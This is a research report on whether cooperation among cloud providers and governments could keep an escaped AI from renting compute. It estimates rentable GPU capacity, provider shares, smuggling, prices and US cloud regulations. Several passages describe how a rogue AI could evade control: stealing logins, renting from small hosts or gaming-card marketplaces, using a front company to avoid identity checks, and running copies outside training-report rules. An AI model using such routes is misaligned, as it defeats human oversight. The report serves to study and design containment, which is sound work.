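The regional neoclouds matter most to a blockade because they have a commercial reason to take new customers. Operators of public supercomputers usually give time to named researchers who have described their project in advance. A rogue AI might steal a researcher's login, but it would struggle to get approved for time of its own.

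The way Nvidia helps to finance neoclouds could make it easier for newcomers to rent from them. Lenders usually want a neocloud to have a single long contract. Nvidia now promises instead to pay for part of a site's capacity even if no one uses it, in return for a share of revenue above a guaranteed minimum, so the neocloud can divide the site among many customers. This suits start-ups and local businesses, but it also increases the capacity that an unknown customer might be able to rent.

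### Announced, delivered and running

Counts of countries vary widely depending on whether they include planned projects or only hardware in use. Richardson and colleagues found existing or planned data-centre projects of some kind in 123 countries outside the United States. Nvidia said in May 2026 that its AI hardware was in use in nearly 40 countries. It also said its partners had more than 80 data centres above 10 megawatts, almost twice as many as a year before, though that total includes American sites. A project on a government's list is therefore weak evidence that anyone can rent a chip there.

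Nvidia's revenue is better evidence than a government's announcement because it reflects equipment customers have bought, but the revenue comes some months before the chips go into service. The plans for Noetra's site date only from July 2026, so the site should count as announced capacity. Nvidia described the 35 European machines as "unveiled", which does not show that they are running.

The gap between forecast and installed neocloud capacity can be large. In August, Nvidia expected its neocloud partners worldwide to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which means about 5 gigawatts had yet to be installed when 2026 began. The delays at Nebius and IREN could hold back some of that capacity, as could a shortage of Nvidia's chips that the company expects to last until at least January 2028.

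The 3 gigawatts already installed provide a check on the estimates of rentable capacity. CoreWeave had 0.85 gigawatts of this, leaving 2.15 for the other neoclouds. At 680 to 920 H100e per megawatt, the range implied by CoreWeave's own fleet, those neoclouds would have had 1.5 to 2 million H100e. The central estimate for the smaller neoclouds and the long tail together is 1.6 million, which could be somewhat low, but not by a factor of two.

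### More governments and more firms

Without state-backed projects, a blockade could cover at most about 92% of rentable capacity. Even if every other provider in the world joined, reaching 95% would require state-backed projects with about 240,000 H100e in total. That would take seven clouds the size of Datasection's cluster in Osaka, or 32 clouds if state-backed capacity were instead spread evenly over 80, two for each of 40 countries.

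The effect on the number of governments depends on who owns the new capacity. Companies from outside the United States and China held 9.5% of rentable capacity in the central estimate. Suppose their share grows by the same proportion as the sovereign share of Nvidia's revenue may have done, from 15% to 21%:

9.5% × (21 ÷ 15) = 13.3%

A blockade could still leave out no more than 5% of the market, so it would need about five-eighths of the capacity outside the United States and China instead of half. If that capacity is spread across countries in the same way as the cloud regions in the 2023 census, 12 governments would have to join the United States and China, for a total of 14. If the share outside those two countries doubled to 19%, the total would be about 17.

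The change is gradual because state-backed clouds have to grow faster than the rest of the market for long enough to shift the total stock of chips. It also affects a blockade that needs high coverage much more than one that needs low coverage. If Chinese companies held 6% of rentable capacity and companies from other foreign countries held 13.3%, the United States alone would still have authority over slightly more than 80%.

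The answer is less clear if we count governments by where the chips are. State-backed projects put accelerators in more countries, but companies' plans for 2030 would also raise the American share of capacity from 67% to 73%.

Even one small new host could be enough for a rogue AI. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 7,000 to 12,000 H100e, depending on the age of its chips. That is about 0.1% of rentable capacity at the end of 2025, but the whole site could run at least 3,400 copies of a model that needs two H100s per copy.

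### Would these clouds be easier to enlist?

When a local company builds a data centre that an American hyperscaler might otherwise have built, an order to the hyperscaler's head office does not cover the site. The blockade's organisers need a separate agreement with the local company or its government, and the government may have chosen a local owner to prevent anyone abroad from giving such an order.

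Much of the capacity outside the United States may already be outside American companies' control. Among the AI projects that Richardson and colleagues found, those operated by domestic companies accounted for 19% of the investment, and those with no identified operator accounted for another 25%. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, they found more than $10 billion of existing or planned data-centre projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator.

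Most state-backed clouds would be much easier to find than the hosts on a marketplace, because they have a known owner, a fixed building and a government that helped to provide the site. That government can issue orders to the cloud under its own law, without a dispute over foreign authority, and it has a strong interest in keeping an escaped AI off infrastructure it sponsored. Someone renting out a gaming card from home has no such sponsor, and a blockade's organisers might never learn that the machine exists.

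These clouds also depend on American suppliers, mainly Nvidia, for chips and sometimes for finance. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But 'Disciplined'* reports that Nvidia had $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds worldwide in November 2026, down from $36 billion a quarter earlier. Nvidia's credit guarantees already take effect only if the partner can build and deliver the computing capacity, and Nvidia could also require partners to refuse service to an identified rogue AI.

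Nvidia might not want to add a shutoff clause to its contracts. It presents itself as a neutral partner to every government and neocloud, and a clause that seemed to let the United States shut off their compute could drive away customers who want independence. The parties may also have to renegotiate existing contracts to add such a clause. Nvidia's influence is therefore better suited to preparing a blockade than to starting one in an emergency, when the host government could act faster.

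A state-backed cloud is probably harder to enlist than another data centre belonging to a hyperscaler that has already joined, but easier than the same amount of capacity scattered among private hosts. Enlisting one is likely to be difficult in countries that distrust the United States and have little contact with the blockade's other members. Those countries might respond better to a neighbouring government or an international body than to the US government, provided that someone had arranged the contact before the emergency.

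## How wrong could the estimates be?

The 26 largest providers hold about 88% of the world's rentable accelerators in the central estimate, but the true figure could be from 78% to 97%. Most of that uncertainty comes from smaller owners, because nobody knows how much capacity they have or how much of it they rent out. Missing location data affects how many governments a blockade would need, but not how many firms. Smuggling matters mainly if China doesn't join the blockade.

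### The owners under "Other"

The owners that Epoch AI groups under "Other" hold roughly a quarter of the world's Nvidia compute. They include most small providers and organisations that don't rent out any compute. Epoch also puts every AMD MI300A, a chip mainly for scientific computing, under "Other".

Because "Other" is a remainder, any error in the large owners' figures carries over into it. Nvidia compute totals about 13 million H100e. If Epoch's figure for the hyperscalers' share of that total is one percentage point too high, "Other" is too small by 130,000 H100e, or 4%. A six-point error would change "Other" by about a quarter. An error that large is possible, because Epoch had to infer the share from Nvidia's rounded statements.

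The Nvidia total could also be too low. Nvidia's chief executive gave sales outside China up to October 2025 as 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately, so the second number means 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI arrives at 4.3 million of the older chips and 2.54 million Blackwells. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, Nvidia's numbers would make the total about 850,000 H100e higher:

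(0.46 million × 2.5) − 0.3 million = 0.85 million

If the hyperscalers bought their usual 60% of that, "Other" would gain up to 340,000 H100e.

The table below shows what such errors do to coverage. It varies the running capacity under "Other" by about a quarter in each direction, and the share that owners rent out from 40% to 80%. The 26 firms are the four hyperscalers with public clouds, CoreWeave, the next 15 neoclouds, five Chinese clouds and the largest provider in the long tail. They have about 7.1 million H100e for rent, including 0.6 million at the 15 neoclouds, which Epoch counts under "Other". If R is everything that owners under "Other" rent out, in millions of H100e, the 26 firms' coverage is:

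7.1 ÷ (7.1 + R − 0.6)

| Running H100e under "Other" | 40% for rent | 60% for rent | 80% for rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 97% | 92% | 88% |
| 2.6 million | 94% | 88% | 83% |
| 3.3 million | 91% | 84% | 78% |

Between the best and worst cases, the capacity outside the 26 firms grows tenfold, from 200,000 to 2 million H100e.

The best case looks unlikely. Nvidia's figure for its neocloud partners' power capacity implied that neoclouds other than CoreWeave had 1.5 to 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If R is in that range, the 26 firms SemiAnalysis first rated have 84–89%, so its claim of 90% may be slightly too high.

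Errors about the hyperscalers matter much less. If Microsoft and Amazon rent out 50% of their running chips instead of 70%, coverage falls from 88% to 87%, and if they rent out 90%, it rises to 89%. Their ranking is also more certain than Epoch AI's overlapping intervals suggest. As Epoch points out, part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and an error in that total would move the estimates for all the large buyers in the same direction.

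### Chips in unknown countries

Epoch's ownership dataset lists chips by period, manufacturer, owner and type, but not by country. Nvidia's accounts don't show which country the chips end up in either, because many pass through server makers before reaching a data centre. Taiwanese customers provided around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year, but Nvidia attributed an estimated 76% of its data-centre revenue from them to end customers in the United States and Europe.

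Customs records give a better estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on these records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Together the two countries have about 82%, so two governments could reach 80% coverage, where the earlier estimate needed three. The other 18% is spread across many countries, and a blockade would need 13 of those 18 percentage points to reach 95%. The customs figures also include chips that nobody rents out.

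The customs figures could be checked against lists of individual sites, but those lists are far from complete. Epoch's Frontier Data Centers hub covers only a minority of the world's AI computing capacity. Three of the best-documented projects, Colossus, Amazon's Indiana campus and Abilene, together had about 1.3 million H100e in late 2025, or 8% of the capacity running worldwide.

Gaps in these lists probably make the United States look more dominant than it is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also finds that the United States dominates the world's large AI clusters, but Chinese clusters are harder to document. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems. Lists of large sites also omit small hosts, such as a company with two racks in someone else's building, and these hosts matter most for the last few percent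 of coverage.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China may therefore have obtained more Nvidia compute illegally than through official channels, which have supplied about 400,000 H100e since 2022.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations alleging that about 282,000 H100e were diverted. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

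Epoch then discounts these allegations, since some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks is detected, which it puts at 10–80%, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Uncertainty about this share is the main reason the range of estimates is so wide. Without the discounts, 282,000 H100e would imply a total of about 350,000 at 80% detection and 2.8 million at 10%. With the discounts, Epoch's median for this method is 530,000.

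The second method starts with dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. It estimates that there were 20 to 200 dealers in 2025 and assumes that most sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a sixtyfold range. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

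Epoch's final figure is an average of simulated results from both methods, with more weight on the first. Averaging narrows the interval, but both methods use some of the same cases and news reports, so their errors are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's interval.

Other estimates provide limited confirmation. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for the same two years, but it built on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which Epoch's second method also follows. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

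Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e. That makes smuggling on the scale of Epoch's lower bound easy to believe, but it is little help in judging the upper bound. Tracing individual shipments finds far less. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips passing through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

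Smuggling moves capacity from "Other" to China without changing the world total, since Nvidia had already booked the sales. If four-fifths of the smuggled chips are running and their owners rent out half of those, as in the central estimate for China's other chips, China's share of rentable capacity rises from 6% to 9% with Epoch's median and to 14% at the top of its range. A blockade without China could then cover at most 91% or 86% of rentable capacity, instead of 94%.

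### Smaller errors

The delay between sale and installation affects the total much more than the shares. If chips take six months to start running rather than three, Epoch AI calculates that about 12 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 instead of 16 million. The estimate of rentable capacity would fall from 8 million to roughly 6 million. The long tail's share would stay at about 12% unless small hosts take longer than large ones to install their chips.

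Retired chips make even less difference. Epoch's total includes everything sold since 2022, and a chip typically lasts three to six years. But the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Second-hand sales could matter more, because Epoch assigns a chip to its first known owner. If a large cloud sells old GPUs to a small host, Epoch still counts them as the large cloud's.

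Counting resold capacity twice would slightly overstate coverage. Microsoft probably rented 560,000 H100e from CoreWeave, and if a survey counted them under both companies, the 26 firms' coverage would rise from 88% to 89%. Nvidia's cloud service creates the same problem, because it reportedly runs on capacity rented from Oracle and neoclouds. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids double counting by listing GPUs under their owner or operator and leaving out tenants.

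Epoch leaves out gaming cards, although many small hosts rent them out. Nobody has estimated how much gaming-card capacity is for rent. Nearly all of it would be in the long tail, so every 100,000 H100e of rentable gaming cards would lower the 26 firms' coverage by about one percentage point.

The H100e unit is a larger problem because it measures peak speed, while memory often limits how well a chip runs a model. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100e. The Qwen model that needs two H100s could fit on a single H200. If the residual capacity were made up of H200s, it could therefore run up to twice as many copies of the model as the same number of H100s.

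Newer chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in speed. On an Epoch index that includes memory and these links, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. If the long tail's chips are like the world's average a year earlier, which is a guess, the 26 firms would have about 93% of the capacity for running agents rather than 88%.

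### What would narrow the range most

The most useful disclosure would be how many accelerators each smaller owner runs and how many it offers to outsiders. In the middle row of the table, changing the rented-out share from 40% to 80% moves coverage by 11 points. Changing the size of "Other" from the smallest to the largest value moves it by eight. CoreWeave had to publish its GPU count to go public, but most small hosts are private companies with no such duty.

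Nvidia could resolve most of the uncertainty about size without naming any customers. It already uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate how much its indirect customers buy. If it published how many final customers fall in each size band and how many GPUs they have bought, researchers could see how many GPUs are in the remainder and how many firms hold them.

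Neither disclosure would show how much capacity is unrented. In the central estimate, each percentage point of vacancy in the long tail adds 10,000 H100e to what a newcomer could rent, enough for 5,000 copies of the Qwen model. Marketplaces could publish vacancy figures fairly easily, because their listings already show which machines are available.

The best new data on GPU locations and smuggling may come from US export enforcement. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer rule to find out how China gets and uses compute. Estimates of how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad are unstable. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access made up more than a third of China's compute. In November, using a new model, it estimated about a fifth.

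ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a November 2026 US rule that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Exporters don't need a licence for buyers headquartered in the US if they report those shipments to the government every month. If the government published even the totals by country, researchers could use them to check the customs estimates.

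## What did the fall and rise of rental prices do to the pool of providers?

The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, then regained about half of that loss by April 2026. The number of providers grew throughout, but the number of machines they had free changed most. On the earlier estimates, a new customer could rent about ten times as much capacity in a slack market as in a very tight one.

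### One-year contracts since 2023

The most consistent price record comes from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month and checks their answers against actual deals. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range covering the middle half of prices, and the table below uses the midpoint of that range. The table treats the whole series as one-year contracts because SemiAnalysis quotes two of these midpoints, $1.70 and $2.35, as its one-year contract price.

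| Period | One-year contract, per H100 per hour | On-demand |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.80 | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $2.85–3.15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $2.50–3.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | Sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | Sold out |

Contract prices fell fastest during 2024, then more slowly for another year. They recovered much more quickly, rising by about a third between January and March 2026.

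### Why prices fell

Providers ordered chips during the shortage of 2023, but many of the chips arrived after it had eased. According to Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, manufacturers expanded production through 2024 and 2025 and delivered GPUs to a market that no longer lacked them. Starting a GPU cloud was also fairly easy for anyone with money and space in a data centre.

Cryptocurrency miners had a head start in renting out GPUs because they already ran buildings full of machines that used a lot of power. CoreWeave began as a mining business in 2017, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says more than 200 neoclouds face ‘guppy-level death’*. Verdict's *Neocloud providers leverage the AI frenzy* reported that telecoms companies, IT contractors and security firms were also renting out GPUs by July 2025. In the UK, Computer Weekly found neoclouds moving into data-centre space that hyperscalers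 had planned to rent and then given up.

Introl claims that more than 300 providers entered the H100 market in 2025. That looks high, since SemiAnalysis's list grew by only 40 firms between March and November, though it leaves out many small sellers. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that the list seemed to be growing every day but that many of the new clouds weren't ready for customers.

Owners pay most of a GPU's cost upfront, so almost any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep is better than none. Owners of H100s also expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do more work for the money, to push H100 rents down further. They therefore cut prices to keep their machines rented while they could.

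### Why they rose again

Demand for H100s held steady or grew in late 2025, despite the arrival of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as more businesses ran open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented machines. AI agents then added to demand, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task. SemiAnalysis also cites image and video generation as a source of demand.

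Supply tightened at the same time. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned clusters. Customers took most of the remaining spare GPUs in January and February.

Normally, expiring contracts would have returned some machines to the market, but AI labs renewed theirs. SemiAnalysis heard of H100 contracts renewed at the price agreed two or three years earlier, and of others extended to 2028. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

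Large providers used the shortage to change their terms. CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. Small customers who couldn't commit to three years would have had to look elsewhere, probably among smaller providers.

### Why the price indices disagree

In October and November 2026, the price of an H100 hour could be anything from $1.79 to $4.50, depending on the seller and on what the index measured:

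| What was measured | Date | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand listings at one low-cost provider, Lium | November | $1.79 |
| Completed rentals at neoclouds | 16 October | $2.74 |
| Posted prices for reserved machines, median | 2 November | $3.26 |
| Advertised on-demand prices, median of 36 listings | 12–18 October | $3.53 |
| Posted on-demand prices, median | November | $3.92 |
| Nebius's on-demand list price | From 1 October | $4.50 |

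The figures for completed rentals and for the 36 listings come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports the Nebius price, which had been $3.85 until the end of September. The other three figures are from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026).

Part of the spread comes from how each index weights providers. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, which tend to be cheaper per chip. Sarı's median counts each provider once, so a small host counts as much as Amazon. Posted prices also vary widely, with the H200 ranging from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft.

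The type of service matters just as much. In the group of GPUs that includes the H100, an interruptible spot machine typically cost 46% less than an on-demand machine from the same provider. An index that combined the two could move because their proportions changed, even if neither price did. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy began publishing separate daily US prices for the two services.

Posted prices can also stay flat during a shortage, because providers rarely change them. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines list prices with contract surveys and gives the hyperscalers extra weight, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from November 2025 to March 2026, while prices for one-year contracts rose by more than a third.

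Some prices fell instead. PulseAugur's *GPU rental prices show early signs of volatility and transparency* summarises a report by Shane Snider in Data Center Knowledge, which found early signs of falling prices in live marketplace listings in spring 2026. In the May edition of Sarı's index, from the research firm AIMultiple, neoclouds' posted H100 prices fell while one-year contract prices rose. In an index from the data firm Ornn, H100 and B200 prices fell to about 23% below their January level before starting to recover in April and May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) ("AI brings old Nvidia graphics cards back into service").

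This suggests that small hosts still had machines to rent out after the big providers had sold out, which would support the earlier assumption that the long tail has a larger share of its capacity free. But the median may instead have fallen because the better machines sold out and their listings disappeared, leaving only the cheap ones.

Analysts also disagree about which prices move first. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the GPU market, argued in April 2026 that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. SemiAnalysis believes that posted prices often follow contract prices. The early months of 2026 fit SemiAnalysis's view better, since contract prices were already rising in January and Ornn's index didn't turn upward until spring.

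All the price indices rose over the summer. Silicon Data's H100 price went from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) ("What GPU depreciation?"). By October, Ornn's prices had risen 35% since January for the H100 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

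According to 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*, the chief executive of the neocloud Crusoe went further and claimed that H100s now rent for more than they did in 2023. That may be true of Crusoe's own contracts, but in SemiAnalysis's survey the April 2026 price was still about a fifth below the early 2023 price.

### A shake-out that is mostly forecast

SemiAnalysis was tracking more providers at the end of the glut than at the start of 2025, and still more by September 2026, even though low prices should have driven the weakest firms out of business. Some of that growth may be because SemiAnalysis searched harder. The 2026 newcomers may also have ordered their chips before prices recovered.

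The pressure on neoclouds in late 2026 came from lenders and investors. High rents don't protect a neocloud from that pressure if it has to borrow for each new site long before the site earns anything. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 fell below 80 cents on the dollar in October, which many investors treat as a sign of distress, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. The Daily Upside reports that the Australian neocloud Firmus abandoned its stock-market listing that month, and that shares in South Korea's Elice fell more than 30% after their debut.

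Forecasts of what happens next vary widely:

- Gartner, a research firm, predicts that four in five neoclouds will fail or be bought by 2030.
- Industry executives expect only seven to ten out of hundreds to survive, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, as Asianet Newsable relays it.
- Elon Musk said that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death" and consolidation. His company SpaceX competes with them.
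- Forrester, another research firm, expects mergers to absorb at least three, according to Sözcü's *Yapay zeka balonunda büyük temizlik* ("Big clean-up in the AI bubble").

None of these forecasts names a neocloud that has already gone bankrupt. A lower estimate comes from Credit Benchmark, which collects banks' views of borrowers. It puts a neocloud's chance of defaulting within a year at 4.8%, Kulp reports. If that rate held for four years, about 18% would default by the end of 2030:

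1 − 0.952⁴ = 18%

Gartner's 80% includes takeovers of firms that never default, which explains some of the gap. Banks presumably also comment more on the larger neoclouds that borrow from them than on small hosts. Some neoclouds are still attracting money. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda during 2026.

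If a neocloud failed, its chips would stay on the market. Mark McDonald of Gartner told Kulp that another company would probably buy them or take control of the business. If ten survivors took over all the other neoclouds, a blockade could reach most rentable capacity through about 20 firms: those ten, the four hyperscalers with public clouds, SpaceX and about five Chinese clouds. But if creditors sold the servers in small lots, dozens of new owners unknown to the organisers could end up with the chips. Neither outcome would affect people who rent out a gaming card they have already paid for.

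### What a glut or a shortage means for a blockade

A glut makes refusal expensive. Suppose a small host has 64 idle H100s and turns away its only interested customer when the going rate is $1.70 an hour. It gives up about $78,000 a month:

64 × $1.70 × 720 hours = $78,336

In a shortage, the same host could refuse the customer and rent the machines to someone else within days, so it would lose very little income by obeying a blockade. It would also have less reason to accept a customer with an odd story or an untraceable payment.

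Closing accounts also works better in a shortage, because the AI would struggle to replace the machines it lost. In September 2026, a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month for each eight-GPU H100 server for a three-month rental and found none, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. An escaped AI could have had the same trouble, even with plenty of money.

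Price matters less than availability. With $1 million a year, an AI could rent 67 H100s at $1.70 an hour or 48 at $2.35, enough to run 33 or 24 copies of the Qwen model that needs two chips per copy. The higher price reduces the number of copies by about a quarter, while the amount of capacity available differs tenfold.

Even a severe shortage leaves some machines for a small customer. In early November 2026, Sarı could confirm that 30% of H100 listings and 57% of listings for the RTX 4090 gaming card were available. A listing may cover only one machine, so these percentages don't measure the share of chips available. But two H100s are much easier to find than the 64 SemiAnalysis looked for in March, so a shortage would slow an AI's growth more than it would prevent the first copy from running.

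High prices also keep old hardware in use and encourage people to rent out more of it. The V100 is almost ten years old but still runs some medium-sized models, and sellers have begun charging about $200 extra for the version with more memory. Each old server that an owner rents out instead of scrapping adds a little to the long tail.

The chips ordered during this shortage could cause the next glut. SemiAnalysis expects data centres outside China to add 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, about twice as much as in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns* reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya expects some of the industry's capacity to go unused that year. Nebius's sales chief says that all of 2027's capacity will sell, but he has a commercial interest in that forecast.

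Prices for newer chips were already falling in late November 2026. The US rent for a B300 fell to $7.19 an hour from $7.72 in October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) relayed a report that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rates by up to 35%. In a note cited by Freedom Bunker, Goldman Sachs links an unusual number of used B300 systems for sale to the new US restrictions on Southeast Asia, where operators are selling hardware they had rented to Chinese firms.

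SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies use about 300 megawatts of capacity through neoclouds in four Asian countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off*. If those neoclouds have as many H100e per megawatt as CoreWeave, that is between 200,000 and 280,000 H100e. Restrictions on such remote access take effect in February 2027. If the neoclouds lost all those customers at once, they would have more capacity to fill than the 180,000 H100e that a new customer could have rented worldwide at the end of 2025.

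## Which laws have tried to enlist cloud providers?

No American or European law in force at the end of 2026 appears to give officials a power designed to cut an AI system off from every cloud. The closest is a US power, created in 2021, to bar a named foreigner or a whole country from American clouds. The government has apparently never used it, because the Commerce Department never finished the rules it depends on.

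Lawmakers wrote most of the other measures for different problems, such as foreign hackers, Chinese companies that rent chips they can't buy, and the training of very large models. These measures would help against an escaped AI only where the problems overlap.

### Identity checks on foreign customers

*Executive Order 13984*, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities. The order was a response to foreign hackers who were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records.

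The proposal took three years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

The proposal would have bound every American company or person that offers IaaS, including resellers. Its definition of IaaS clearly includes GPU rental, since it covers any service that lets customers run software they choose, from free trials to whole machines. BIS estimated that the rules would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure includes only direct providers, and the high one adds 1,812 telecoms resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud services. Twenty-five looks too low for today's market, since SemiAnalysis was tracking 323 GPU clouds worldwide by September 2026. The rules would still have applied to American providers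 that BIS hadn't counted.

Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. If a foreign customer was a company, the provider would have had to verify the identity of anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. Providers would have kept the records for two years after an account closed or was last active, and reported to BIS every year.

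The BIS proposal set no minimum size for the provider or the rental. BIS decided against exempting small firms because attackers could use even a small unregulated provider. In this respect, the proposal suits a blockade better than most later designs.

Its main weakness for a blockade is that it did not require providers to verify American customers. Under the 2021 order, any company organised under US law and any person located in the United States counts as American. If an escaped AI persuaded or paid someone to register a company in Delaware, the provider would record the company's details but would not have to check them. BIS asked the public whether those details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

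The proposal seems to have gone no further. FR Tracker, a website that automatically follows federal rules, listed no final version of *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) in February 2026, though that is weak evidence. The 2021 order appears to remain in force. A presidential message in the US House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*, from the Congress that began in January 2025, cites it as part of the response to a continuing cyber emergency.

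### Reports of large training runs

The 2024 proposal also carried out part of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI from October 2023. A provider would have had 15 days to tell BIS about any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The provider would have had to report the customer's name, the training run's dates, the type of chip, the estimated number of operations, how the trained weights would be protected, and any thefts of weights in the previous four years.

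BIS left the size threshold for later. Biden's order had set a provisional one of 10²⁶ operations, which is far beyond a small rental. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so two of them would need about 800 years to reach the threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds a year) ≈ 800 years

The duty applied only to training, which the proposal defined as any process by which a model learns from data. An escaped AI that rents chips to run copies of itself isn't training anything, so even with a lower threshold, a provider could host thousands of copies without having to report them.

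President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The order had been the basis for these reports and for a duty on American providers to make their foreign resellers check identities.

### Special measures

The second part of the 2021 order comes closest to a power to impose a blockade. It would let the Commerce Secretary forbid American providers to open or maintain certain accounts, or attach conditions to them. These "special measures" take two forms:

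- **By country.** The Secretary could restrict accounts for any foreign person in a country where a significant number of people use American clouds for cyberattacks or resell them to attackers.
- **By person.** The Secretary could restrict accounts held by or for a particular foreign person with a record of doing either.

A special measure would require providers to refuse a customer, whereas an identity check only establishes who the customer is and leaves the provider to decide what to do. One decision would bind every American provider, however small, and would cover new and existing accounts, including resellers' accounts. American companies own about 85% of the world's rentable accelerators, according to the earlier central estimate.

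The real coverage would be lower, because BIS proposed to exempt the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Large cloud providers often sign contracts with overseas customers through a local subsidiary, so an order that did not bind those subsidiaries could miss many of the accounts that give American companies such wide reach.

The procedure is also slow, because before acting the Secretary would have to consult six other senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General, and weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate customers. A special measure would last up to a year, and the Secretary could extend it.

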